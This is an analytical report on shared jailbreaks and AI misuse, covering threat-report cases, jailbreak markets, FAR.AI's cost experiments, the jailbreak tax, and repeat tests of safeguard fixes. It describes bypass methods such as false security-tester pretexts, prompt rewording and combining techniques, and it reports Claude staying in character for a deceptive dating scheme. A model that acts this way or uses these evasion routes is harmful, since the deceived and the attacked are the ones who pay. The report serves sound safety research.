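Other users apparently didn't disguise their requests. The producer in Bangladesh named the program that sent requests to Claude "fake_news_3" and used it to generate at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories. Anthropic doesn't mention Claude refusing any of these requests. The producer did rotate through 29 accounts to avoid usage limits and detection.

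The most systematic search for jailbreaks came from companies trying to copy Claude. A developer can improve its model by training it on a better model's answers, especially if they include step-by-step reasoning, so Anthropic hides most of Claude's reasoning. One Chinese lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique for extracting it. Most of the techniques failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, used the same technique as each other, but Anthropic doesn't say whether one learned it from the other.

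These jailbreaks were private and used on a scale that no forum member could match. Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot AI between May and July 2026, though it doesn't say how many involved the technique. The search shows what a well-funded organisation can do without public help. It is weaker evidence about ordinary criminals, who have smaller budgets and want different things from the model.

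### Fraud and hacking

Scammers mostly ask for things a model is supposed to provide. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men. It placed advertisements on social media, had a chatbot play a flirtatious receptionist, and then passed each target to a human "mentor" who demanded larger and larger payments. OpenAI estimates that the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it could not verify the sums in the scammers' records. The report mentions no jailbreak. The scammers asked for advertising copy, translations and help with their accounts, and some gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

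A larger dating fraud worked in a similar way. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was running more than 4,700 invented personas, which talked with at least 25,000 people who had been told the service was fully human. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed how the business made money. In a few cases Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A jailbreak would have added little, because the deception was in how the studio presented the service to its customers.

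Hackers are more likely to need something a model should refuse, but the recurring problem in Anthropic's six hacking cases is stolen access. A French-speaking activist used only stolen API keys to attack European political parties and related organisations for a month, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Members of the extortion group ShinyHunters took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. With a stolen key, someone else pays for the work and takes the blame, but Claude can still refuse. Anthropic rarely explains why Claude complied. Part of the reason is probably that hacking overlaps with legitimate security work.

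People can sometimes get past an AI model's safeguards by falsely claiming that they were hired to test security. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) describes how a small group of relatively unskilled hackers did this with Claude and ChatGPT, which they used to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records. The pretext is plausible, and there is no indication that they copied it from anyone.

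People who encounter strong safeguards seem to switch to other models more often than they find a jailbreak. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which have its strictest protections. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up, and switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. A platform for life-science researchers in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve automatically used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. This behavior fits the argument about available alternatives, though the platform's customers may have received worse answers from those models.

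### Influence operations and misinformation

An influence operation tries to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic describes nine, run by or for governments, political movements and commercial firms. Most of the text these operations requested was unremarkable. A Kenyan user asked for batches of 50 posts praising the energy minister, reusing a template they had written for shops' marketing. A French advertising agency had Claude rewrite real news stories with a political slant. The deception was in publishing the text through fake accounts and invented journalists, and Claude did not necessarily see that step.

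Claude refused some requests, but two users found ways to continue without a jailbreak. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources. In an operation aimed at Malaysian voters, Claude identified one document as material for political defamation, and the user negotiated milder wording. A good jailbreak might have helped both users, since they wanted accusations against particular people.

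OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The reports described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models, many of them Chinese, running on the organisation's own computers. An operation of that size can continue after losing access to one model or one jailbreak.

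Reaching an audience was harder than producing text. Anthropic rates the spread of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (a single community on one platform) to six. It rated eight operations, placing one in category one, three in category two, three in category three and one in category four. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible response. The category four operation, in the Central African Republic, broadcast through an established radio station.

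OpenAI found the same pattern in posts by a network linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda outlet. Some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The main difference seemed to be the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

The number of outputs is therefore a poor measure of the harm from misinformation. If nobody reads the first thousand articles, a shared jailbreak that produces ten thousand more does little harm. These figures may understate the danger, because Anthropic often catches operations before they have built an audience, and the ones it misses may be more successful. A crowd, such as the 4chan users who flooded social networks with racist pictures, also starts with many real accounts, while a single operator has to create fake ones.

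### Jailbreaks and access for sale

Criminals can buy jailbreaks instead of finding their own. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* reports on a study by Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, which tracks fringe websites. He found that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), underground markets also offer jailbroken models, custom models and AI-powered hacking services.

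Anthropic's release of Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 quickly attracted interest. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* (2026) describes a forum user who asked whether anyone had tried a jailbreak on the new models and said that cheap prompts were for sale on Telegram. The day before the release, a Telegram user had claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all the major models, including Claude Opus 4.8, but gave no prices. On 10 June, a Russian speaker on another forum claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions on information security, and posted a demonstration, the complete jailbreak file and an explanation for anyone to use.

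ZeroFox found nobody offering a jailbreak for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Telegram, and it doesn't report testing any of the claims. The forum post is good evidence that somebody shared a file within a day of the release, but not that the file unlocked anything dangerous. Buyers and readers also had little time to use it, since Anthropic announced the government order that led to Fable 5's withdrawal on 12 June. Anthropic later found no malicious hacking on Fable, which could mean that the jailbreak didn't work, that few people used it, or that the company missed its use.

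The largest numbers in this field are the least informative. Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* (2026) counted 17.4 million posts about AI and illicit activity in October 2026, almost twice September's 8.8 million. Posts on Telegram, mostly advertising, more than doubled, from 6.3 million to 13.6 million. Flashpoint warns that sellers repeat their advertisements across many channels, so the number of posts is not a count of separate products or people. It also changes its search terms over time.

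A small number of sellers could produce a rise of that size. If 100 sellers each used software to post an advertisement every hour in 100 channels, they would generate 7.4 million posts in October, slightly more than the whole increase on Telegram. These numbers are invented, but the count could double in this way without a single new customer. Most of the posts may not be about jailbreaks either. About a million of them dealt with using AI to fool identity checks, and that category shrank by 11% during the month.

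The products are hard to trust. Flashpoint describes an advertisement for an AI hacking tool that the seller said was built on Mythos 5.1 and had already attacked real targets. Nobody has verified either claim. Anthropic keeps its Mythos models from the general public, so the tool either relies on stolen or improperly resold access or runs on a different model. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly gave customers a different model and installed software that stole their passwords. Storm-2139, the network that Microsoft sued, is evidence that some services do work, though it sold image generation rather than hacking tools.

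There is better evidence of a trade in access to AI models than of a trade in jailbreaks. Thieves collect API keys that companies have left exposed in apps and public code, brokers buy the keys, and resellers use each one until it runs out or stops working. Other resellers open large numbers of accounts under false identities. One relay that Anthropic found served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the life-science platform in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

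Resold access makes account bans less effective, as Storm-2139's stolen keys did. It also makes an account's history less useful to reviewers, because the history mixes requests from unrelated people. A shared jailbreak would be more useful to people with resold access, because they could retry it without risking their own accounts. But many resellers' customers just live in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, so the size of the trade is a poor measure of how much of it is criminal.

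### What extremists share

Researchers were writing about extremists' use of jailbreaks before the recent rise in attacks. *Say it's only fictional* (Molas and Lopes, 2024) examines their use by the far right. Neves, who leads a team that monitors extremist groups, gives more recent examples from several movements, some closer to a shared jailbreak than others.

Sovereign citizens, who believe that ordinary laws don't apply to them, are the clearest example of people sharing prompts. On X and Telegram they exchange prompts and links to conversations, work out together how to get the answers they want, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. They are coordinating their use of a chatbot, but much of that use may not break any safeguards, since they often want legal arguments that support their beliefs. On 4chan, Neves found people sharing guides and tools for getting past safeguards to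 make sexual images without consent, the same pattern as in the documented image cases.

The evidence about jihadists is weaker. In June 2025 the Afghan branch of Islamic State told supporters that AI was morally neutral and advised them which tools to use. Some Telegram channels now teach followers about AI, but the lessons Neves describes cover encryption, protecting personal data and avoiding surveillance. Islamic State supporters on another chat service discussed models sold without safeguards and asked for help using them. Neves does not report that Boko Haram or any other jihadist group trains members to jailbreak models.

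Neves's main concern is that criminals will pass their methods to extremists through people who belong to both groups. The best example is the Com, a loose network whose members engage in hacking, sexual extortion and violence. Sellers in its channels advertise AI tools for finding people's private details, controlling malware on a victim's computer and choosing victims from databases, and they offer giveaways and free access to attract users. These tools could harm their targets even without a jailbreak, but here too the evidence is mainly advertisements. Neves notes that at least 5,040 people or organisations were harmed in cases linked to the Com over five years. That total covers all of the network's activities, and nobody has worked out how many of the cases involved AI.

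### Open models and the rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does not sell AI models or monitoring services, though it does want organisations to take its security advice. On 24 November 2026 it reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers were using software that security professionals had designed to test their own defences, in which AI agents carry out the steps of an attack. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that attackers combine this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". As the title of the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) suggests, the tools exploited no new kinds of weakness, but they made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

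Three weeks earlier, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws but said that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in their exploitation. This and the later statement may both be right, because the November attacks used familiar weaknesses and the earlier warning concerned new ones. Victims' reports may also have taken some weeks to reach the agency. The evidence for the rise is recent, and the NCSC did not give a figure for it.

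Developers have also seen attackers use models that developers cannot monitor. The Chinese campaign that OpenAI described is one example. In another, a military researcher in China ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service, then installed it with a model that ran on local computers. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the system kept working. Developers learned of these models only because the same people also used ChatGPT or Claude.

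Shared jailbreaks probably account for only a small part of the rise since September. The NCSC's explanation doesn't require them, and Anthropic links none of its cases to a public jailbreak. The timing also fits other causes better. People have been posting jailbreaks since 2022, and none of these reports identifies a new one that spread widely in September. But Axios had already reported in July that open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading companies' models.

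Jailbreaks could still contribute in ways that are hard to see. A framework can include a prompt that gets a model to comply, and everyone who downloads the framework then uses that prompt, perhaps without knowing it is there. Someone who runs an open-weight model may use a copy whose refusal training another person has removed. In both cases one person's work helps many others get past refusals, as a jailbreak posted on a forum does, but there is no post for researchers to count. If much of the rise comes from shared techniques, they are most likely built into these tools rather than pasted into chatbots as prompts.

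## Experiments on what a reusable jailbreak costs and produces

Experiments can measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and the quality of the answers it produces, which forum posts and threat reports rarely show. In July 2026 FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave runs, searched for universal jailbreaks on four leading models and added up what the search cost.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

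In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from research papers, public code, and the forums and chat servers where people share techniques. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for another 500.

The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Trying every attack on every request and model would have taken more than two million conversations, so they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on half of those, on all 72. Even with this shortcut, the project took several hundred thousand prompts. The researchers counted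 an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three-quarters of the 72 requests in one or more domains.

Three automated graders checked whether each answer complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful detail the researchers expected. People also graded 600 answers. Measured against the human grades, the automated graders wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes, so the totals below are probably too low.

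| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of each one found at random | Estimated cost for one attacker, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; none found for biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; none found for biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
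| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

The team tested the models under nearly identical conditions, sending each one the same attacks and requests through its developer's API. It tested Gemini about two weeks before the others, and it screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower reasoning setting. The lower setting should have made those two models easier to jailbreak, so it doesn't explain why they resisted the attacks.

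The average cost is the money spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The last column estimates what one person would spend to find a first jailbreak and confirm on about 100 requests that it is reliable. This estimate accounts for near-duplicates, because a person is less likely to find one of ten versions of the same idea than one of ten separate ideas.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, gives an even lower average of $24 for hacking jailbreaks on Grok. The average for one domain can be lower than the $58 overall because a jailbreak that works in several domains counts once toward the overall average and once toward the average for each of those domains. The full results don't support the announcement's claim that $58 is enough to get harmful information in every domain. A jailbreak had to work in only one domain to count, and none met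 the standard for biology on Grok 4.5. On the previous version, Grok 4.3, ten of the expert's attacks met that standard. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3, or more so.

On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random attacks, but more efficiently, by relying on a small set of effective building blocks. A developer that learned to recognise those building blocks might therefore stop many of the 385 at once.

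The $14,200 is a lower bound calculated from a search that found no working attack. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would, so an attacker choosing attacks at random would need to try more than 330 on average. A longer search that also found nothing would have given a higher bound.

The bound also applies only to this kind of search. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, which can beat stronger safeguards but were too expensive to run on this scale. Gleave reports that a universal jailbreak has since gotten GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood the search, to help with cyberattacks. By December 2025, Davies and his team at the AI Security Institute had broken every system they tested. The result for Fable 5 is weak evidence about the model as first released, because FAR.AI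 tested it after Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak that led to the model's suspension.

### Paying once for a shared technique

In the safety case, people who copy a shared jailbreak save the time it took to find. They also save the money. Split evenly, the $14,200 cost would be $284 each for a closed group of 50 and $7.10 each for 2,000 readers of a public post, though in practice the readers pay nothing. The cost therefore deters misuse only if it deters everyone who might publish, including hobbyists who do it for fun and sellers who expect to earn the money back.

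After a fix, someone has to pay for a new jailbreak. The next table shows what it would cost to keep a working jailbreak for a year if every replacement cost as much as the first. It uses FAR.AI's estimate for hacking on Grok, the lower bound for the two stronger models, and the two jailbreak lifetimes from the earlier example, one for a public post and one for a closed group.

| Cost of finding one jailbreak | Developer fixes each after 3 days | Developer fixes each after 180 days |
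|---|---|---|
| $206 | About $25,000 a year | About $420 a year |
| $14,200 | About $1.7 million a year | About $29,000 a year |

Strong safeguards and fast fixes therefore multiply each other's effect. A closed group could afford a technique for even the better-defended model if it lasted six months, at under $600 per member, but few hobbyists could afford to replace one every three days. The assumption that each technique costs the same to find is doubtful, though, because a finder who knows why the last one worked may need much less effort for the next. That would make fast fixes less valuable than the table implies.

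FAR.AI's dollar figures also understate the full cost, because they cover what the developer charges for the requests but not the attacker's time, banned accounts or the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit. The search on Grok was cheap partly because other people had already published the ideas, which saved a lot of money. FAR.AI's announcement estimates that a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes with a search engine.

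Sometimes a later user doesn't have to search for a new jailbreak. In *Security Stress Test*, a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Finding a jailbreak for harassment or misinformation would probably cost less than any of FAR.AI's estimates, since developers guard against those harms less carefully.

### Newer models and larger contests

The models in FAR.AI's comparison are no longer the newest, and rankings can change quickly. The security company F5 (2026) also ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its August index, but a later version of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, above Fable 5.1. F5's index covers common attacks, so a high score doesn't mean a model would withstand an expert.

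In November 2026, Gray Swan estimated that a single attempt to get past the safeguards on biological weapons had a 6.2% chance of success against Gemini 4 Neon, 3.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol and 2.9% against GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures are not directly comparable with FAR.AI's. A 3% chance per attempt might mean that one technique in 33 works every time, which would be very useful to share, or that every technique works occasionally, which would be much less useful.

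The company's public contest that month better shows how unevenly the ability to find jailbreaks is spread. Over 12 days, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to a set of anonymous models and got past the safeguards 157,308 times. Only 1,179 people, about one in four, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. The contestants were volunteers who could win prizes, so the share who succeeded would presumably be lower among ordinary users. If three-quarters of such volunteers fail without help, a published jailbreak could greatly increase the number who succeed. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and 11.4% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest.

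None of these tests measures how much over-blocking a developer accepted to get its result. FAR.AI's method would give the highest score to a model that refused everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also counts how often a model answers harmless requests about the same subjects. The index leaves out manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgment. For now, it also leaves out non-consensual sexual imagery, the form of group misuse with the best-documented victims.

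### Whether a jailbroken model becomes less capable

A jailbreak can give a model extra work besides answering the question. Nikolić and colleagues measured the resulting loss of quality in 2025 and called it the "jailbreak tax". A large tax would help developers, since an attacker who got past the safeguards would have a worse model.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that jailbreaks reduce performance less in more capable models. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked the company's real safeguards. As a stand-in for harmful requests, the models answered multiple-choice questions from five tests, mostly in biology. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its usual score when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost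 7.7% when it could reason at length.

Weaker models often failed because they couldn't understand disguised questions. Stronger models could, and had more ability left for answering them. Jailbreaks that added more text tended to reduce performance more. Performance also fell more on questions that required reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the test that depended most on reasoning and 12.0% on the one that depended most on recall.

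Despite this loss, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker would therefore do better with the jailbroken Opus 4.6 than with unrestricted access to the weaker model, at least on questions like these. This supports the earlier argument that the harm a jailbreak adds depends on the gap between the jailbroken model and the best alternative.

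Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search that Davies and colleagues developed, was the most effective technique and among the least damaging to model performance, lowering Opus 4.6's score by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues used it to get between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers, depending on the model. One run produced 135 reusable pieces of text. FAR.AI excluded adaptive searches of this kind as too expensive, but a group that could pay for one run would have many variants to share or hold in reserve.

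Even Opus 4.6 lost up to about a quarter of its score on some of the tests, so Timm and colleagues overstate the result when they cite this work as evidence that the tax disappears in more capable models. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on a multi-step agentic task.

Small losses in accuracy can add up over a long task. Suppose a project needs ten correct answers in a row and nobody checks them. A model that keeps 92.3% of its accuracy on each answer has about 45% of its original chance of completing the project, while one that keeps 66.9% has about 2%. Real errors are not independent, and a competent user would catch some, but the calculation shows why a multiple-choice test may understate how much a jailbreak harms performance on serious work.

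The tests probably also overstate the results that a person using the jailbreak would get. For every jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and reported the best result, and no single way was best for more than a fifth of the jailbreaks. Somebody who copies a prompt from a forum has no answer key to check the results against and may not know which way is best. The Anthropic researchers advise developers not to rely, in a safety case, on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. That still seems right, since the most dangerous users are also the most likely to get the best results from a jailbroken model.

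More capable models don't seem to be much more resistant to jailbreaks. Davies found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation.

### Medical misinformation from three models

The jailbreak tax matters less for misinformation, which has to be persuasive and escape removal but doesn't have to be correct. *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs* (Hussain, Zhao and Vincent, 2025) tested how easily models would produce false health claims and how easily software could detect those claims.

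The researchers had GPT-3.5 write jailbreaks to use against itself, and revised the failures until they had 109 that worked. They used the jailbreaks to seek support for three false claims: that COVID-19 vaccines cause mpox, that colloidal silver is a safe treatment for vulnerable people, and that the pandemic was a hoax. They then ran every jailbreak three times on each of three models, which gave 981 answers.

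The jailbreaks produced misinformation 85.9% of the time on GPT-3.5, 89.0% on Meta's Llama 3.1-8B and 80.7% on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They worked about as often on Llama and Gemini as on GPT-3.5, even though nobody had written them for those two models. The rates are high partly because the researchers kept only jailbreaks that had already succeeded once on GPT-3.5. All three models were available in late 2024, and the study doesn't show how often current models would comply.

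The researchers compared the models' answers with 791 Reddit posts that contained health misinformation. Both used invented sources and were written to sound credible. The answers tended to use structured arguments, while the Reddit posts relied more on personal stories.

Simple text classifiers distinguished the models' misinformation from Reddit misinformation with 99.0% accuracy, and from factual Reddit posts with 99.3% accuracy. Their accuracy was only 86.5% when distinguishing Reddit misinformation from factual Reddit posts.

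This pattern suggests that the classifiers had learned to recognise AI writing rather than falsehood. The comparison included no accurate health advice written by a model, which the classifiers might have flagged just as readily as the misinformation. Rewriting an answer as a personal story might also evade detection, but Hussain and colleagues did not test edited answers.

An accuracy of 99.3% is less impressive on a real forum, where most posts are harmless. If one post in 100 came from a jailbroken model, and the classifier was wrong equally often about both kinds, then in every 10,000 posts it would catch 99 of the model's 100 but also flag about 69 harmless ones, so about two in five flagged posts would be harmless.

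The study contains a real example of the same problem. Gemini, acting as a fact-checker, agreed with human reviewers on 95.5% of a sample of 200 Reddit posts. But the researchers found that 20 of the 160 posts it labelled as misinformation in two of the Reddit collections were not misinformation. These included jokes and people's accounts of their own treatment. A moderator could use such a tool to decide what to read first, but removing everything it flagged would remove posts by many people who had said nothing false.

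The researchers also suggest filtering the requests before a model answers them, because the jailbreaks used a more varied vocabulary than 96 genuine health messages to ChatGPT. That evidence is weak because the jailbreaks were shorter, and short texts score higher on this measure just by having less room to repeat words.

### From a harmful answer to harm

An answer that counts as a success in these experiments may never hurt anyone. Other things have to happen before it causes harm, and they depend on the kind of harm.

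FAR.AI's graders checked whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess, not whether an expert would agree with it, so a detailed answer with a mistake that made it useless would still pass. Even with accurate instructions for a weapon, the user would have to find materials, acquire practical skills and avoid being caught. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far biology tests of AI are from estimating real risk.

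In hacking, a jailbroken model's answer is often closer to a usable attack, because an attacker can run the code, see at once whether it works, and ask the model to correct it. Gleave writes that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in offensive operations.

The number of people a misinformation campaign deceives depends heavily on how many see its posts. Suppose a jailbroken model writes 850 usable false posts, a user publishes them all, and the site removes nine in ten. If the remaining 85 reach 100 people each and 1% of those people believe them, the campaign deceives 85 people. If one of the posts reaches a million people, it deceives 10,000 on the same assumption. Doubling the jailbreak's success rate would matter far less than one popular account sharing a post. These numbers are invented, but they fit the case of the French agency whose fake news articles mostly drew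 little response. Hussain and colleagues tested whether models would write the posts and whether software could detect them, but they did not show the posts to readers, so their experiment doesn't show how many people would believe one or act on it.

Abuse aimed at one person takes the fewest steps to cause harm. The message doesn't have to be true or believed, and it can do harm as soon as the target reads it. Counting abusive messages would therefore come closer to measuring harm than counting weapons instructions, but FAR.AI's comparison covers only weapons and hacking. A test of abuse would also have to count how many people could use the same jailbreak against the same target, because a hundred messages in an evening can do much more than a hundred times the harm of one.

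## Repeat tests: whether fixes hold and techniques return

How much the effort of finding a jailbreak deters misuse depends on how long the jailbreak keeps working. Few researchers have measured this, which requires testing the same technique, or a variant of it, on more than one date.

### How developers fix a technique

A fix begins when somebody reports a jailbreak or the developer's monitoring flags one. Staff reproduce it by running the technique on a range of forbidden requests, to see how reliable it is and what else it unblocks. After changing the safeguards, they run it again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes this routine for every jailbreak reported to the company.

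The quickest change is a filter that recognises the wording of a known prompt. One example may be enough to build it, but users can often get past it by rewording the prompt. Retraining a classifier takes more work. The developer gathers examples of the technique, has a language model write more, adds harmless requests for contrast, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June 2026 was a fix of this general kind. The developer can replace a classifier without otherwise changing how the model behaves.

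Teaching the model itself to refuse is slower, because the developer has to check that the new version hasn't become worse at ordinary work. But every product that uses the new version then has the refusal built in, even if it doesn't use the developer's classifiers. This is probably the longest-lasting step, though the next model has to be taught the refusal again.

Meanwhile, the developer can act against people who used the technique. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reviews accounts that cross a set threshold for hacking risk. It may block more of an account's requests, cut off its access to the most advanced hacking help, ask the user to apply for verified access, or ban the account. A ban can take effect immediately, but it doesn't stop the prompt from circulating.

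Every new filter or classifier also needs a check for over-blocking. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested a new system by running it in the background on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system flagged 0.05% of them. OpenAI accepted more over-blocking when it released GPT-5.6 Sol, whose hacking safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Users whose harmless requests are blocked can retry them on a less capable model. This reduces the inconvenience, and the model's lower capability limits what an attacker could gain by doing the same.

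Testers do not always get to retest the final safeguards. Davies's team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 before its release, and OpenAI updated the safeguards several times in response. But the version OpenAI gave AISI had a configuration error, so the team could not confirm that the final safeguards stopped its attack. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked every serious hacking jailbreak it had verified from its other outside testers.

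### How a fixed technique returns

The simplest way to make a blocked technique work again is to reword the prompt, which undid much of OpenAI's November 2023 fix for popular forum prompts. Another way is to combine the technique with a second known one, so that the result no longer resembles the examples on which the developer trained its classifier. A developer can't collect an example of every combination, since the 67 building blocks in FAR.AI's search alone make 2,211 pairs and 47,905 sets of three. Most combinations fail, but some of FAR.AI's random ones were universal jailbreaks.

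A technique that works on one company's model can also work on another's. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) offers an explanation of when this happens. A language model converts each prompt into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and gives similar numbers to prompts it treats as similar. The researchers gave 10,000 harmless prompts to 20 open-weight models. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others whose representations in a given model were most similar to it. They judged two models to be more alike the more these lists overlapped.

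Angell and colleagues then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model, took ten answers to each, and scored them for how harmful and useful they were. A jailbreak that was strong on one model was more likely to work on another if the two represented text in similar ways, and no pair of very similar models showed weak transfer. To test whether similarity was the cause, they trained some models to imitate the harmless answers of others. The models became more alike, and jailbreaks transferred between them more often.

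If this is right, many jailbreaks exploit how models process text, and companies whose models process it similarly share the weakness. One company's fix would then leave the others exposed. The study didn't cover hosted models protected by classifiers.

A protection can also weaken when a company releases a new model. On OpenAI's test of difficult requests involving graphic violence, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden content in 87.7% of its answers, GPT-5.5 in 80.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 70.8%. The rate fell even though each release was better at most tasks than the one before it. The test measures only the model's own refusals and leaves out the company's other safeguards, so users of the finished product may see a smaller decline.

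Downloaded copies of open-weight models never get the fix, and *Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem as irreversible. These models are becoming more useful to attackers. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Fixing a hosted model therefore keeps its hacking ability from attackers for perhaps half a year, until a model without working safeguards offers something similar.

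### Old techniques on new models

The longest series of repeat tests concerns health disinformation, meaning false claims spread on purpose. For *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) asked five chatbots in September 2023 to write articles claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer and that an alkaline diet cures cancer. If a chatbot refused, they tried two common jailbreaks. They reported their findings to the developers and tested again 12 weeks later.

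In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in November 2025 with newer models, six false claims and the same two kinds of jailbreak. The 2023 columns below cover only the two cancer claims.

| Chatbot | September 2023, direct requests | December 2023 | November 2025, direct requests | November 2025, with a jailbreak |
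|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused all 40 | Refused, even with a jailbreak | 0 of 30 answered | 0 of 60 answered |
| ChatGPT | Answered 40 of 40 | Answered only with a jailbreak | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Google's Bard, later Gemini | Answered 37 of 40 | Answered without a jailbreak | 0 of 30 | 58 of 60 |
| Microsoft's Copilot | Refused all 40 | Answered without a jailbreak | 14 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
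| Meta's Llama models | Answered 36 of 40 | Answered without a jailbreak | 14 of 30 | 52 of 60 |
| Grok | Not tested | Not tested | 19 of 30 | 35 of 60 |

Copilot's safeguards changed the most in the first 12 weeks. In September 2023 it also refused all 80 attempts with a jailbreak, but by December requests succeeded without one. Menz and colleagues could not tell whether Microsoft had removed the protection deliberately. ChatGPT ran on the same model, GPT-4, and answered every request in September, so Copilot's refusals probably came from safeguards that Microsoft had added around the model. Developers can install such safeguards quickly but can apparently also lose them easily.

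By November 2025 the two products' results had reversed. ChatGPT refused all 90 requests, while Copilot, which ran on a closely related model, answered 60 of them. Modi and colleagues say Copilot's safeguards had declined since 2023, but they compare the results with those from September 2023. The protection was already gone by December 2023, so the November 2025 test shows that Microsoft had not restored it almost two years later.

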